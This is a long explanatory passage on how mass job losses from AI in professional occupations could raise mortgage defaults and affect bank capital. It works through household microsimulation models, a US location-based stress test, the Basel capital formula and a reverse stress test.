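Two households each earn $120,000 a year. The first owes $360,000 on a home worth $380,000, which gives a loan-to-income ratio (LTI) of 3 and a loan-to-value ratio (LTV) of 95%. The second owes $600,000 on a home worth $1.2 million, an LTI of 5 and an LTV of 50%. With 30-year loans at 6.5%, their debt service ratios (DSRs) are 23% and 38%. If an AI shock halves both incomes, the DSRs rise to 46% and 76%.

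The second household will almost certainly have to stop paying or sell. If it sells and costs take 10% of the price, it has $480,000 left after repaying the bank. The first household might be able to keep paying on half its income if it cuts all its other spending. If it cannot, a sale leaves it $18,000 short of repaying the bank, and the bank bears that loss unless the household can find the money. The second household is therefore less risky for the bank, even though it is more likely to miss payments.

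In expensive technology cities, people who bought years ago can have a high loan-to-income ratio (LTI) but a low loan-to-value ratio (LTV), because prices have risen since. AI layoffs there might cause many missed payments and forced sales but few losses for lenders, unless the sales themselves pushed prices down sharply. Recent buyers with small down payments are in the most danger because they tend to have both a high LTI and a high LTV.

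### Are well-paid borrowers protected?

College graduates headed 45% of the mortgage-holding households studied by Gerardi and colleagues but only 23% of those in default. The record so far therefore supports the usual argument that white-collar borrowers are safer because they have savings, severance pay, a working partner and home equity. But some of the gap exists because graduates lose their jobs less often, and an AI shock would remove that advantage.

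The household in the opening section owes $360,000 on its mortgage and pays $2,275 a month. Suppose it has $20,000 in savings and takes home $8,000 a month, $5,300 of it from the main earner, who is then laid off with three months' pay. If the household cuts its other spending to $3,500 a month, the partner's $2,700 leaves it $3,075 short each month. Severance and savings would cover that gap for nearly a year, even without unemployment benefits.

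If the new job pays 75% of the old salary, roughly what experienced workers recover in the long run after a mass layoff, the household can cover its bills again. If it pays half, the household is $425 short every month and has no savings left. If both partners work in the same occupation and are laid off together, with three months' pay each, their money runs out in under eight months.

Savings and severance protect borrowers well against a job search of ordinary length, but much less against the loss of a profession. The evidence on job loss does not fully cover the loss of a profession. Long-term unemployment reached record levels in the years after 2008, so the 5-point estimate already includes some very long job searches, but a laid-off accountant in those years could still expect employers to need accountants again.

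The risk of default builds up the longer a household is out of work. If a jobless household with no savings left has a 2% chance of defaulting each month, its chance of defaulting is 11% within six months and 38% within two years. A bank that took its default rates from six-month spells of unemployment would badly underestimate defaults from two-year spells, even if it had the monthly risk right.

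Home equity is the protection most likely to last through a long spell without work, but it mainly protects the bank. A household that sells before arrears build up avoids default but loses its home. Negative equity weakens this protection for high earners too. Gerardi and colleagues cite research finding that, three years after the loans were made, the richest fifth of borrowers accounted for 13% of the mortgage debt in arrears among 2003 loans and 23% among 2006 loans, which were made just before house prices collapsed.

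Severance also makes borrowers' financial trouble harder to spot. Ganong and Noel found that about a third of defaulters with home equity had more money coming into their accounts around the time of default than a year earlier. They suggest severance payments and withdrawals from retirement savings as possible reasons. A bank that monitors deposits for early warnings could mistake a laid-off programmer's severance for a raise.

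### Why countries differ

Nearly all the evidence above is American, and two features of the mortgage contract make it risky to apply to other countries. One is recourse, the lender's right to pursue the borrower for any debt that the sale of the home does not cover. Gyourko and Tracy list Arizona and Washington among the states where lenders lack this right, along with California for loans used to buy a home. Lenders therefore largely cannot pursue home buyers in Seattle and San Francisco for the remaining debt.

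The strategic account predicts more defaults in non-recourse states, but Ganong and Noel found no extra strategic default there. American lenders rarely use recourse even where they have it, so the comparison is weak evidence about countries where lenders do use it. In Britain and most of Europe, a borrower who gives up the home still owes the shortfall. This probably reduces defaults somewhat. It also gives laid-off borrowers a stronger reason to cut other spending and keep paying the mortgage, which moves some of the damage from banks to shops and other employers.

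The other feature is whether the interest rate is fixed. Most American borrowers fix their rate for the whole loan, so those who fixed at 3% keep that rate. On the same $360,000, a 3% loan costs about $1,520 a month instead of $2,275 at 6.5%, so the savings and severance of the household above would last more than 15 months instead of nearly 12. A laid-off borrower who recently took out a loan at 6.5% will struggle to refinance even if rates fall, because lenders want to see an income.

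British borrowers fix their mortgage rates for a few years at a time, and many Nordic borrowers have rates that move with the market. In an ordinary recession, the central bank cuts rates, so payments on adjustable-rate loans fall along with incomes. When Campbell and Cocco assume that incomes and interest rates fall together, fixed-rate loans default significantly more often than adjustable ones. When rates rise, adjustable-rate borrowers have more trouble paying.

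An AI shock might not bring rate cuts. If the economy kept growing while accountants and programmers lost their jobs, as in Barr's "jobless boom", central banks would have less reason to lower rates. A British accountant could then lose a salary and, a few months later, reach the end of a cheap fixed-rate deal. A stress test for a British bank would need to consider both events together. For an American bank, the date of the loan might be more informative.

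## Testing borrowers one by one

A bank that knows its borrowers' jobs, savings and payments can work out what would happen to each one instead of relying on averages. A household microsimulation applies a shock to every household in a sample and counts those that can no longer pay. Central banks have run such models for about twenty years, mostly to study higher interest rates and ordinary recessions. The two best-documented models, from the Bank of Canada and the European Central Bank, each have a step where a modeller could add job losses in particular occupations, though neither was built for that purpose.

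### The calculation

1. Collect the households. A survey or a bank's own records supply each household's pay, occupations, savings, mortgage payment, mortgage balance and home value. In a survey, each household stands for a number of similar ones in the population.
2. Assign job losses by occupation. An analyst might have a 12% chance of layoff and a nurse a 2% chance. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each worker, and an analyst who draws less than 0.12 loses the job. Another draw decides how long the worker stays out of work.
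3. Replace the lost pay with unemployment benefit for as long as the benefit lasts.
4. Subtract essential spending and debt payments from the household's income.
5. Take any shortfall out of savings, month by month.
6. Flag the household once its savings run out and it cannot make the payment. Three missed payments count as a default.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a few thousand times with new random draws. The share of runs in which a household defaults within a year is its PD. Multiplying that by the LGD and the balance gives the expected loss on each loan, and the modeller adds these up.

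Steps 3 to 5 amount to one line of arithmetic:

Savings at month's end = savings at its start + pay + benefits − essential spending − debt payments

The borrower misses a payment in the first month that the right-hand side is negative. This rule is crude, because most of the hard-pressed borrowers that Gerardi and colleagues studied kept paying. A modeller could replace the rule in step 6 with the hazard equation from the previous section, using each household's simulated job status and savings as inputs.

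### A web developer and a nurse

A web developer and a nurse recently bought a $700,000 home with a $600,000 mortgage at 6.5%, which costs them about $3,800 a month. They take home $10,000 a month, $6,500 of it from the developer's job. They spend $4,500 a month on essentials and have $24,000 in savings. The developer loses the job without severance pay and collects $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits for six months, about as long as most American states pay them in normal times.

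For those six months, the couple takes in $5,500 a month and spends $8,300. The $2,800 monthly gap reduces their savings to $7,200. After that, their ability to cover their expenses depends on the developer's next job.

| What happens to the developer | Monthly shortfall from month 7 | First missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Back at the old salary after six months | None | Never |
| Out of work for two years | $4,800 | Month 8 |
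| New job after six months, take-home pay 30% lower | $250 | Month 35 |

In the two-year case, the loan is in default by month 10. In the pay-cut case, the couple gets by for almost three years, well past the end of a nine-quarter stress test.

The month-35 failure is not very believable, because the couple could avoid it by spending $250 less a month. But if the new job paid 40% less, the shortfall would be $900 a month and they would first miss a payment in month 15. In the two-year case, the spending assumption hardly matters, because cutting another $500 a month from the start of the layoff delays the first missed payment by only one month.

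To estimate the couple's PD, suppose the developer's chance of layoff at the start of the year is 12%, and a quarter of these layoffs last ten months or more. In 1,000 runs, the developer loses the job in about 120 and the couple defaults within the year in about 30, so the PD is 3%. If house prices fall by 15% and selling costs take 10% of the price, the bank recovers $535,500 on the $600,000 loan, so the LGD is about 11% and the expected loss is about $1,900.

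### Where an occupation shock enters the Canadian model

*Household Risk Assessment Model* (Peterson and Roberts, 2016) describes the Bank of Canada's version, HRAM, which has appeared in the Bank's stability reports since 2008. It uses a survey of about 12,000 households a year and simulates their finances quarter by quarter for three to five years. The modeller supplies a national scenario for unemployment, incomes, interest rates and house prices, and HRAM adjusts the households so their totals match it.

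At the start of each quarter, the model compares the unemployment rate in the scenario with the share of households still out of work. It then fills the difference with new layoffs:

Chance of layoff = (new unemployment needed ÷ share of households in work) × relative layoff risk

The relative layoff risk averages one across working households. It depends on age, sex, education, region, job tenure and six broad job categories, one of which is "high-skill services". The model assigns higher risks to people in construction and manufacturing and to people without a degree. Without adjustment, it would assign most of the layoffs from an AI shock to the wrong households.

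A modeller can fix this by changing the relative risks. Suppose the scenario requires 10% unemployment and 7% of households are already out of work. The average chance of layoff among the rest is then 3 ÷ 93, or 3.2%. If exposed occupations make up a tenth of the households in work and have five times the average risk, their chance of layoff is 16%. To keep the average at 3.2%, the risk for everyone else has to fall to 0.56 times the average, or 1.8%. National unemployment is still 10%. Running the model once with concentrated layoffs and once with the usual pattern would isolate how much the concentration adds to arrears. Peterson and Roberts mention that users can change the pattern of layoffs, but their own scenarios keep the usual one.

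Two further steps need changing for an AI shock. HRAM draws the length of unemployment at random from 1 to 99 weeks, regardless of occupation. People who find work again also return to their old pay, so the published model does not include pay cuts like the developer's 30%.

HRAM's spending and benefit rules are harder on high earners. The model assumes that an unemployed household needs at least 45% of its former pay for spending, while benefits replace 55% of pay up to a ceiling, which was C$501 a week under the 2013 rules. Someone who had earned C$45,000 would get the full 55%, but someone who had earned C$150,000 would get about 17% and would need savings to cover most of their spending as well as the mortgage. The actual benefit system has this ceiling, but well-paid households can probably cut their spending below 45% of a large salary. Peterson and Roberts chose the 45% figure to make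 the model reproduce the actual arrears rate, rather than estimating it from household budgets.

### What the Canadian simulations show

Arrears started at 0.47% of household debt. A two-percentage-point rise in unemployment increased simulated arrears by 84% in the third year, and a six-point rise increased them by 153%. When Peterson and Roberts also raised borrowing rates by four points, arrears nearly quadrupled to about 1.8%. That combination is relevant to an AI shock in which the economy keeps growing and interest rates stay high.

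Arrears depended heavily on savings. They were 91% higher if households could use only 20% of their financial assets than if they could use all of them, and 282% higher if they could use none. Some high earners had little saved. In 2013, 12% of indebted households in the top quarter by income had savings that would cover at most four months of debt payments, compared with 16% of all indebted households.

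More recently, Bank of Canada staff simulated mortgage arrears in a long trade war, which also begins with layoffs in particular industries. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) found that the share of mortgages at least 90 days behind could match or exceed its level in 2008–09. The staff gave a range because they could not estimate precisely how rising unemployment and falling house prices would reinforce each other. MoneySense's *A long trade war could mean more financial stress* put the simulated rate at over 0.5%, still below the peak of more than 0.6% in the 1990s. A concentrated shock can therefore push missed payments to a level not seen in a generation while more than 99% of mortgages remain less than three months behind.

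The trade war has since done less damage than the Bank feared. The Bank of Canada's *Households* (2026) still identifies a sharp rise in unemployment as the main risk to households. Borrowers with large mortgages relative to their income hold about 17% of mortgage balances, and their arrears have risen more than other borrowers' have. The Bank's *Overall assessment* (2026) lists AI as one of three key risks to the financial system, but it discusses share prices, cyber attacks and the debts of companies building AI infrastructure, and does not simulate AI layoffs.

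### The euro-area model

In *Assessing the efficacy of borrower-based macroprudential policy using an integrated micro-macro model*, Gross and Población García (2016) built a model on a household survey covering 15 European countries and reported results for seven. They wanted to compare limits on loan-to-value ratios with limits on debt payments, but the model also works as a stress test.

Their model predicts employment person by person. Each adult gets a score based on age, sex, marital status, education and whether they were born in the country:

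Chance of unemployment = 1 ÷ (1 + e^score)

The published German estimates give a married, German-born woman of 40 with a degree a score of about 3.9 and a 2% chance of unemployment. Without the degree, her score is about 2.7 and her chance of unemployment is 6%. The score does not include occupation, so a graduate whose profession was disappearing would look safer than a plumber without a degree.

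The modeller would add an occupation shock to the score as an extra term. Subtracting about 2 from the score of everyone in the occupation would raise the graduate's chance of unemployment from 2% to 14%, the same 12-point increase that financial analysts had in the earlier severe case. The model then adds the same constant to everyone's score so that the simulated unemployment rate matches the rate in the national scenario. If the modeller leaves that national rate unchanged, this adjustment will offset the analysts' job losses by putting other people into work. An AI scenario with a net loss of jobs therefore needs a higher national rate as well.

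The model next combines the members of each household. Each quarter it subtracts any shortfall from their liquid assets, and it records a default if those assets fall below zero. Living costs are a fixed share of income, whether from pay or benefits. In Germany the share is 84%, and benefits replace 36% of take-home pay. A worker who takes home €3,000 a month therefore has €480 left for debt payments while employed, and €173 out of a benefit of €1,080 after a layoff. Income falls by €1,920 a month, but the money left for debt payments falls by only €307, because the model assumes that the family immediately cuts its living costs by almost two-thirds.

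That assumption understates the danger of job loss. It also makes households with large debts look fragile even when everyone is in work, since only 16% of take-home pay is ever available for the mortgage. Even so, in the simulated results, a household's chance of unemployment affected its PD more than its LTV or DSR did.

Economists have since used the model in other settings. *The effectiveness of borrower-based macroprudential policies*, by Giannoulakis, Forletta and colleagues, splits the results by borrowers' income and wealth, which any test of a shock to professionals would also need to do. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Portuguese Borrower-based Measure in the Covid-19 Context* (Neugebauer, Oliveira and Ramos, 2024) applies the model to Portugal during the pandemic and finds that limits introduced in 2018 on new lending reduced household loss rates, partly by lowering the chance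 of default.

### A test by location

The mortgage analytics firm RiskSpan has come closest to quantifying an AI mortgage shock in the United States. Unlike the models above, its exercise uses loans and their locations and does not simulate household budgets. Anderson and Kogler took the total rise in unemployment and fall in house prices from the 2008 crisis and moved them to the metropolitan areas with the highest AI exposure scores. They then ran about 500,000 loans, worth $196 billion, through RiskSpan's credit model.

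| | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative defaults | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Cumulative losses | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Defaults, LTV of 40% or less | 0.96% | 2.24% |
| Defaults, LTV above 80% | 5.97% | 12.62% |

Dividing losses by defaults gives a loss given default of about 14% in the baseline and 30% in the AI scenario. Defaults doubled and the loss on each more than doubled, so total losses more than quadrupled. Defaults rose by more than 8 percentage points in Washington, San Francisco, Boston and Seattle, compared with 2.6 points in Riverside.

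Anderson and Kogler gave the most exposed cities the largest shocks, so the link between exposure and defaults holds "by construction", as they say, and the geographic pattern is not a finding about AI. They also ran only a baseline and an AI scenario. Without a third run that spread a shock of the same size evenly across the country, or distributed it as in 2008, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from concentration and how much from repeating 2008.

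The loans also differ from those that big banks typically hold. They are "non-QM" mortgages, which fall outside the American standard for a qualified mortgage. Many go to self-employed people who prove their income with bank statements, or to landlords who qualify on the rent a property earns. For the landlords' loans, the borrower's occupation matters much less than whether the tenant can pay. Lenders have packaged these loans into securities, so investors would bear most of the losses.

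RiskSpan sells credit models and offers to run the same analysis on clients' portfolios. It ran this test shortly before the planned release of a model estimated on non-QM loans themselves, so the new model might give different numbers. The test still shows roughly what a 2008-sized shock in the cities most exposed to AI would do to one kind of loan, if RiskSpan's model is right about how those loans behave.

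Across the 810 securities in the sample, the percentage-point rise in defaults had almost no relationship with how exposed each security's loans were to AI. Anderson and Kogler suggest that differences in loan quality hid the effect, and that each security contained loans from so many places that no security was very concentrated. A bank that lends across the country may get similar protection from spreading its loans, which a local lender in Seattle would lack.

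### Where the models break

Small samples are the most obvious problem. If financial analysts are as common in Canada as in the United States, a survey of 12,000 Canadian households would include about two dozen of them. A 12% cut in their jobs would put about three out of work. If the true default rate among analysts were 10%, an estimate from 24 households would typically be off by about six percentage points. Running more simulations does not help, because every run uses the same 24 households with the same savings and mortgages.

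Modellers can combine similar occupations, pool several years of surveys or use a bank's own loan files. They can also build a synthetic portfolio, as Hurlin and Pérignon did for France, but the results depend on how well the invented borrowers resemble real ones.

Data on savings are also poor, although the Canadian results show how much savings matter. Survey respondents leave out or misjudge what they have, and a bank sees only the accounts its customers keep with it. National totals can't fill this gap because they hide differences between households. Pugh, Webley and Sheikh (2025), in *Household balance sheets and mortgage payment shocks*, found that Canadian households' savings had grown significantly since 2019, especially among homeowners without a mortgage. Giving every household the average increase would therefore make mortgage borrowers look safer than they are.

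The simulated households also behave too rigidly. Borrowers in HRAM cannot sell their homes to avoid arrears, as many professionals with plenty of equity would, but they can renew a mortgage while unemployed, when a real borrower might struggle to refinance. In the euro-area model, a household that defaults never recovers, and the bank is assumed to take the home in 95% of cases. Neither model lets a partner take on extra shifts or a bank defer payments for a year. The models therefore probably overstate defaults among well-off borrowers after a short shock. After a long one, borrowers run out of these extra options, and the models' estimates may be closer to the truth.

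Gross and Población García advise against running their model for more than two years. The model does not add new borrowers, so after the riskiest households default early, the remaining population looks safer than a real one would. Simulating an AI shock that unfolds over four years would require a model that adds new borrowers.

Couples who work in the same field are a bigger problem for an AI scenario than for a normal recession. Peterson and Roberts's published equations give each household a single employment status, that of its head, so two layoffs count the same as one. Gross and Población García predict each adult's employment separately, but the score does not make one partner's layoff more likely when the other loses a job.

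If the nurse in the earlier example were also a web developer, still earning $3,500, one company closure could put both partners out of work in the same month. With benefits of $2,000 and $1,700, the couple would be short $4,600 a month and would miss a payment in month 6. If both returned to their old pay in month 7, they could catch up within three months and avoid default. In the one-earner version, a six-month layoff caused no missed payments. A modeller can allow for joint layoffs by giving each occupation its own random shock in addition to each person's separate draw, so that programmers tend to lose their jobs at the same time.

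### Checking the models against past recessions

Peterson and Roberts tested HRAM on Canada's 2008–09 recession, when unemployment rose from 6.3% in 2006 to a peak of 8.6%. They started with households surveyed in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and ran the model on the actual path of the economy up to 2011. Simulated arrears rose by about as much as real ones, but the rise came a couple of quarters late and faded too soon. Peterson and Roberts suggest that some borrowers defaulted before they had to, and that lenders kept loans in arrears on their books for longer than in the model.

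This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for an AI scenario, because a model can get total arrears right while assigning them to the wrong people. In HRAM, every household that falls into arrears is unemployed at the time, whereas only 16% to 19% of Canadians who filed for bankruptcy were. Bankruptcy is not the same as arrears, but the gap suggests that illness, divorce and lost overtime cause financial trouble that the model leaves out.

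A better test would check which borrowers fell behind on their mortgages as well as how many did. Gerardi and colleagues found that a household head's unemployment adds about 5 percentage points to an American family's chance of falling behind, and a microsimulation that starts with the families they studied should reproduce that effect. If it had 30% of unemployed borrowers falling behind, it would be wrong about job loss even if its total for the recession was about right.

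The modeller should also set the spending rule and other settings using one recession and then test them on another. The pandemic recession is a poor choice unless the simulation includes the emergency payments and payment holidays that governments and lenders provided.

Local slumps would test the occupation step directly. When oil prices collapsed in the mid-2010s, house prices in Houston, Oklahoma City and Calgary fell 5% to 15%, according to Anderson and Kogler. A modeller could start with Canadian households from 2014, simulate job losses only among oil workers and at the businesses that depended on them, and compare the simulated arrears in Alberta and Ontario with the arrears lenders reported. If the model placed the arrears in the right province and among the right households, its results for programmers would be more credible. It would still be untested on workers whose old jobs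 never come back, since many oil workers could expect to return when prices recovered.

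## From defaults to bank capital

The web developer and nurse's $600,000 mortgage carried an expected loss of about $1,900. Whether a bank would bear that loss depends on who owns the loan. American lenders sell most of the mortgages they make, whereas banks in Britain, Canada and the euro area keep most of theirs.

### Who holds the loans

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* put mortgage debt on American homes at $14.8 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. That total is higher than Citrini's $13 trillion partly because it includes home equity loans and mortgages owed by small landlords.

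| Holder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government-backed agencies | $9.5 trillion | 64% |
| Banks | $3.0 trillion | 20% |
| Credit unions | $0.8 trillion | 6% |
| Private securitisations | $0.5 trillion | 4% |
| Insurers, finance companies and others | $0.9 trillion | 6% |

The agencies are mainly Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bundle the loans they buy into securities and guarantee repayment to investors. If a borrower defaults, the loss falls on the agency, on private investors who have agreed to share its risk, and in a bad enough slump on taxpayers. Banks owned $1.86 trillion of these securities at the end of 2025, according to FRED's *U.S.-Chartered Depository Institutions; Total Agency Issued Residential Mortgage Pass-Through Securities* (2026). Those holdings lose value when interest rates rise, but not when homeowners stop paying.

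If every American mortgage lost 1% of its value to defaults, the loss would be $148 billion, and banks would bear about $30 billion, or a fifth. Their share of losses from an AI shock would probably be larger, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cannot buy very large loans. In 2026 their limit for a single-family home is $832,750 in most of the country and $1,249,125 in the most expensive areas. Banks keep many of the loans above the limit, which go to high earners in places like San Francisco and Manhattan. But the web developer's mortgage is small enough that a lender could have sold it, as are those of many accountants and analysts. The Federal Reserve's accounts do not divide the loans by size, so they don't show how much of high earners' debt the banks hold.

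British banks have no equivalent of Fannie Mae to sell mortgages to. Home loans in Britain totalled £1.76 trillion in mid-2026, according to the FCA's *Commentary on Mortgage lending statistics Q2 2026* (2026). Building societies, which their customers own, and the banks they own hold 29% of the market, according to *Building societies account for nearly a third of all first-time buyer lending*, an article in the trade magazine MPA. Commercial banks hold most of the rest. Lloyds had 18.9% in 2023 (MPA, *Largest mortgage lenders in the UK*), and Barclays and Santander each had about a tenth at the end of 2025 (Jones, 2026, *Total mortgage lending up 20% in 2025*).

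Five banks hold about 65% of the C$2.7 trillion in Canadian home loans and home equity lines, according to *Mortgage Lenders in Canada* (2026) by WOWA, a price-comparison site. Canadian law requires insurance on any mortgage with a down payment below 20%. The federal housing agency, CMHC, insured 20.5% of Canadian mortgages in June 2026, and private insurers cover others. A Toronto accountant who defaults after putting down 10% would therefore cost the bank little, while one who put down 25% could cost it something if home prices had fallen a long way.

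Euro-area banks also keep most of their home loans. They fund some of them by selling covered bonds, which are backed by a pool of mortgages, but they remain responsible for any loan in the pool that goes bad. An occupation shock in Paris or Frankfurt would therefore reach bank capital more directly than the same shock in Chicago.

### Losses arrive before defaults

Accounting rules make banks set aside money, called provisions, for the losses they expect, before any foreclosure happens. Each addition to provisions comes out of that year's earnings. A bank that concluded in March that many of its borrowers would lose their jobs to AI would have to add provisions in March, even if all of those borrowers were still making their payments.

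In Canada, provisions have risen well ahead of mortgage arrears. In its *Residential Mortgage Industry Report* (2026), CMHC found that the median bank's provisions had grown from about 0.05% of its mortgage balances in mid-2019 to 0.15% in mid-2026, close to the highest in more than a decade. The share of bank mortgages at least 90 days in arrears was only 0.28%, compared with 0.24% just before the pandemic. Trade tensions and falling home prices around Toronto explain much of the banks' caution, and CMHC does not attribute any of it to AI.

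### The Basel formula

Banks cover expected losses from earnings and hold capital to absorb unexpected ones. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees international banking rules, lets approved banks use their own estimates of a loan's PD and LGD to calculate how much capital it needs. Many large British, European and Canadian banks use this internal ratings-based approach for mortgages. American banks mostly use fixed risk weights instead, and the weight for a sound first mortgage has long been 50%.

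For a mortgage, the capital requirement K, as a share of the loan, is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) ÷ √0.85) − PD]

N is the normal distribution, or bell curve. It gives the probability that a result falls below a given number of standard deviations from the average, and G converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The formula is based on a model in which every borrower has a score for ability to pay, the scores follow a bell curve, and anyone whose score falls below a cut-off defaults. With a PD of 0.2% and an LGD of 20%, the calculation runs as follows.

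1. G(PD) is the cut-off. For a PD of 0.2% it is −2.88, so a borrower defaults only with a score nearly three standard deviations below average.
2. G(0.999) is 3.09, which represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. Multiplying it by √0.15 gives 1.20. A slump of that size lowers everyone's score by 1.20, which has the same effect as raising the cut-off to −1.68.
3. Dividing by √0.85 adjusts for the fact that, once the state of the economy is known, borrowers' scores differ only through individual luck and so vary a little less. The result is −1.82.
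4. N turns −1.82 back into a probability, 3.4%. In the terrible year, 3.4% of these borrowers default instead of the usual 0.2%.
5. Subtracting the PD removes the ordinary losses, which the bank should already be covering with the interest it charges. That leaves 3.2%.
6. Multiplying by the LGD of 20% gives a K of 0.64%. The bank needs $6,400 of capital for every $1 million it has lent to such borrowers.

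Basel's basic requirement is capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, so the risk weight is K divided by 8%, or 12.5 × K.

| PD | Default rate in the terrible year | K | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.64% | 8% |
| 0.4% | 5.7% | 1.06% | 13% |
| 2.0% | 17.6% | 3.13% | 39% |
| 2.2% | 18.8% | 3.31% | 41% |

In both halves of the table, PD rises by 0.2 percentage points. On $100 million of loans, that adds about $420,000 to the capital requirement for the safe borrowers and about $190,000 for the riskier ones. The curve is steepest near zero, so a small error in a very safe borrower's PD changes required capital more than an equal error in a riskier borrower's. If AI makes safe-looking professionals slightly more likely to default, the formula requires much more capital relative to the bank's starting requirement.

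### What the single factor leaves out

The 0.15 in the formula is a correlation, a measure of how closely any two borrowers' scores move together. It is the same for every pair, whether they are two programmers in Seattle or a programmer in Seattle and a nurse in Cleveland. The formula treats the state of the economy as the only thing borrowers share and everything else that happens to them as independent. This lets a bank calculate the capital for each loan without looking at the rest of its portfolio. It also means that a bank with 40% of its mortgages in one occupation needs no more capital than a bank with 4%, if the PDs are the same.

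An AI shock to programmers violates that assumption because it hits them all at once, in a year when the economy may be doing well. Suppose borrowers in the same occupation share a second influence on their scores that raises the correlation between any two of them from 0.15 to 0.25. A bank that lent only to programmers with a PD of 0.2% would then need capital of 1.20% of its loans, instead of 0.64%, to be safe in a year that was terrible for both the economy and programming. Real banks lend to many occupations, so their shortfall would be smaller, but it would be largest at lenders that serve one industry or city.

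The added correlation of 0.10 is made up, and nobody can estimate the real one for AI from past defaults. The formula also assumes PD is a stable long-run average, with good and bad years around it. If AI permanently reduces demand for programmers, that average changes, and the old PD would be wrong even with the right correlation.

Banks choose the PD estimates, subject to supervisors' approval, so it matters how they interpret news about AI. In *Headwind or tailwind?*, Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026) found that after ChatGPT came out, banks in four large euro-area economies cut their PDs for private companies in highly AI-exposed industries by about 5%, and by less for companies that depend heavily on labour. The cuts make sense because AI may save companies money, but the savings may come partly from employing fewer accountants, who may then struggle to repay their mortgages.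 Banks have no borrower-level data of the same quality on how AI affects households, so a bank might lower the PD on an employer's loan and leave the PDs on its employees' mortgages unchanged.

More sophisticated models would not necessarily help. Fraisse and Hurlin (2024), in *Modèles internes des banques pour le calcul du capital réglementaire (IRB)*, a note on banks' internal capital models, argue that machine learning could predict defaults better and in some cases lower capital requirements, but that its results are hard to interpret. A model trained on decades in which accountants almost never defaulted would predict almost no defaults among them in the future.

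### Hurlin and Pérignon's test

Hurlin and Pérignon include AI exposure in the capital calculation. Their stress test models each borrower separately, and AI can weaken a household's ability to repay through job loss or lower pay. If the safest-rated borrowers are the most exposed, the risk is concentrated in the part of the mortgage book where banks hold the least capital. As AI adoption intensifies in their synthetic French portfolio, capital requirements rise six times as much in the safest class of borrowers as in the riskiest.

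Hurlin and Pérignon have since argued in the magazine *The Banker* that stress tests should include occupational AI exposure, according to HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*. The direction of their result is convincing because it follows almost automatically from the shape of the Basel curve and the fact that exposure rises with income.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. In the table above, an equal rise in PD increased the capital requirement by 66% for the safe loan and 6% for the riskier one, an elevenfold difference in relative terms. The curve alone can therefore produce a gap of six times or more, even if AI adds the same number of percentage points to every borrower's PD. A sixfold gap does not by itself show that professionals' default risk rises more than other people's.

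A large relative increase in PD can add only a small amount to losses and capital requirements. If AI doubles the PD on €1 million of very safe mortgages from 0.2% to 0.4%, the expected annual loss rises from €400 to €800, and the capital requirement from about €6,400 to €10,600. Many banks already hold more capital than this because the separate leverage ratio rule requires capital of at least 3% of total exposure, whatever the risk weights.

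The link from AI exposure to default is an assumption, and will remain one until enough people have lost jobs to AI to measure how many stop paying their mortgages. A stress test may also show smaller losses in France than it would elsewhere. A 2024 report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes a market with low fixed rates and very few losses. Since 2021, rules there have limited debt payments to 35% of income and loans to 25 years, with exceptions for up to a fifth of new lending. A French accountant near the 35% limit would still have serious trouble making payments after losing half their salary.

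### Working backwards from the buffer

A reverse stress test starts with a bad outcome and works back to what would cause it. The modeller calculates how many exposed borrowers would have to lose their jobs to push a bank into trouble, instead of choosing values for exposure, adoption and the share of work cut. People can then debate whether that number of job losses is believable.

A hypothetical bank has $40 billion of mortgages and $20 billion of other loans. The mortgages have a PD of 0.4% and an LGD of 20%, so their risk weight under the Basel formula is 13.3%. The other loans have a risk weight of 100%. Risk-weighted assets come to $25.3 billion, and with a CET1 ratio of 12% the bank has $3.04 billion of capital. The minimum ratio is 4.5% and the buffer above it is 2.5%, so the bank enters the buffer when its ratio drops to 7%.

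Borrowers in AI-exposed occupations owe 30% of the mortgage debt, or $12 billion. Suppose that a quarter of those who lose their jobs default within a year. This is harsh, far above the 5-point effect of unemployment that Gerardi and colleagues found. The extra loss is then

Extra loss = exposed debt × share laid off × share of those who default × LGD

If 12% lose their jobs, as in the earlier severe case for financial analysts, the loss is $12 billion × 0.12 × 0.25 × 0.20 = $72 million. The last two columns of the table show the CET1 ratio, first with the old risk weights and then with risk weights recalculated from the higher PD. Neither column includes the bank's earnings.

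| Exposed borrowers laid off | Their PD | Extra loss | CET1, old risk weights | CET1, new risk weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3.4% | $72 million | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| 40% | 10.4% | $240 million | 11.1% | 8.0% |
| 74% | 18.9% | $444 million | 10.2% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 25.4% | $600 million | 9.6% | 6.5% |

Nearly three-quarters of the exposed borrowers would have to lose their jobs before losses began to reduce the bank's buffer, and even if all of them did, some of the buffer would be left. In the extreme scenario for financial analysts, only 27% of their jobs disappear. Mortgage losses alone are therefore very unlikely to make a bank like this one fail.

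In the last column, at a 12% layoff rate, the CET1 ratio falls by 2.2 points. The $72 million loss accounts for only 0.3 of them, and the rest comes from higher risk weights, because the formula now rates $12 billion of once very safe loans as fairly risky. Hurlin and Pérignon identified this effect, which would not occur at an American bank with fixed 50% risk weights. In practice the risk weights would rise more slowly and by less than the table suggests, because PDs are supposed to be long-run averages and one bad year changes them only partly.

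The result depends much more on LGD. If house prices fell so far that the bank had to assume an LGD of 40% on all its mortgages, a 12% layoff rate would bring the ratio down to about 7.1%. The result also depends on how much of the mortgage debt exposed workers owe. If they owed 60%, as they might at a lender in a technology city, the same layoffs with the original LGD would bring the ratio to 8.3%.

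If the bank earned as much relative to its risk-weighted assets as the 32 banks do in the Federal Reserve's 2026 recession scenario, it would make about $1.4 billion over nine quarters before loan losses, roughly 20 times the mortgage loss in the first row.

A reverse test can mislead if people treat its answer as unique. Layoffs of 74% with an LGD of 20% leave this bank in nearly the same position as layoffs of 12% with an LGD of about 40%, although the two scenarios are very different. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research group at the London School of Economics, recommends running several scenarios because one cannot cover the risks that matter, and a reverse test also needs several.

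### Other loans that would go bad at the same time

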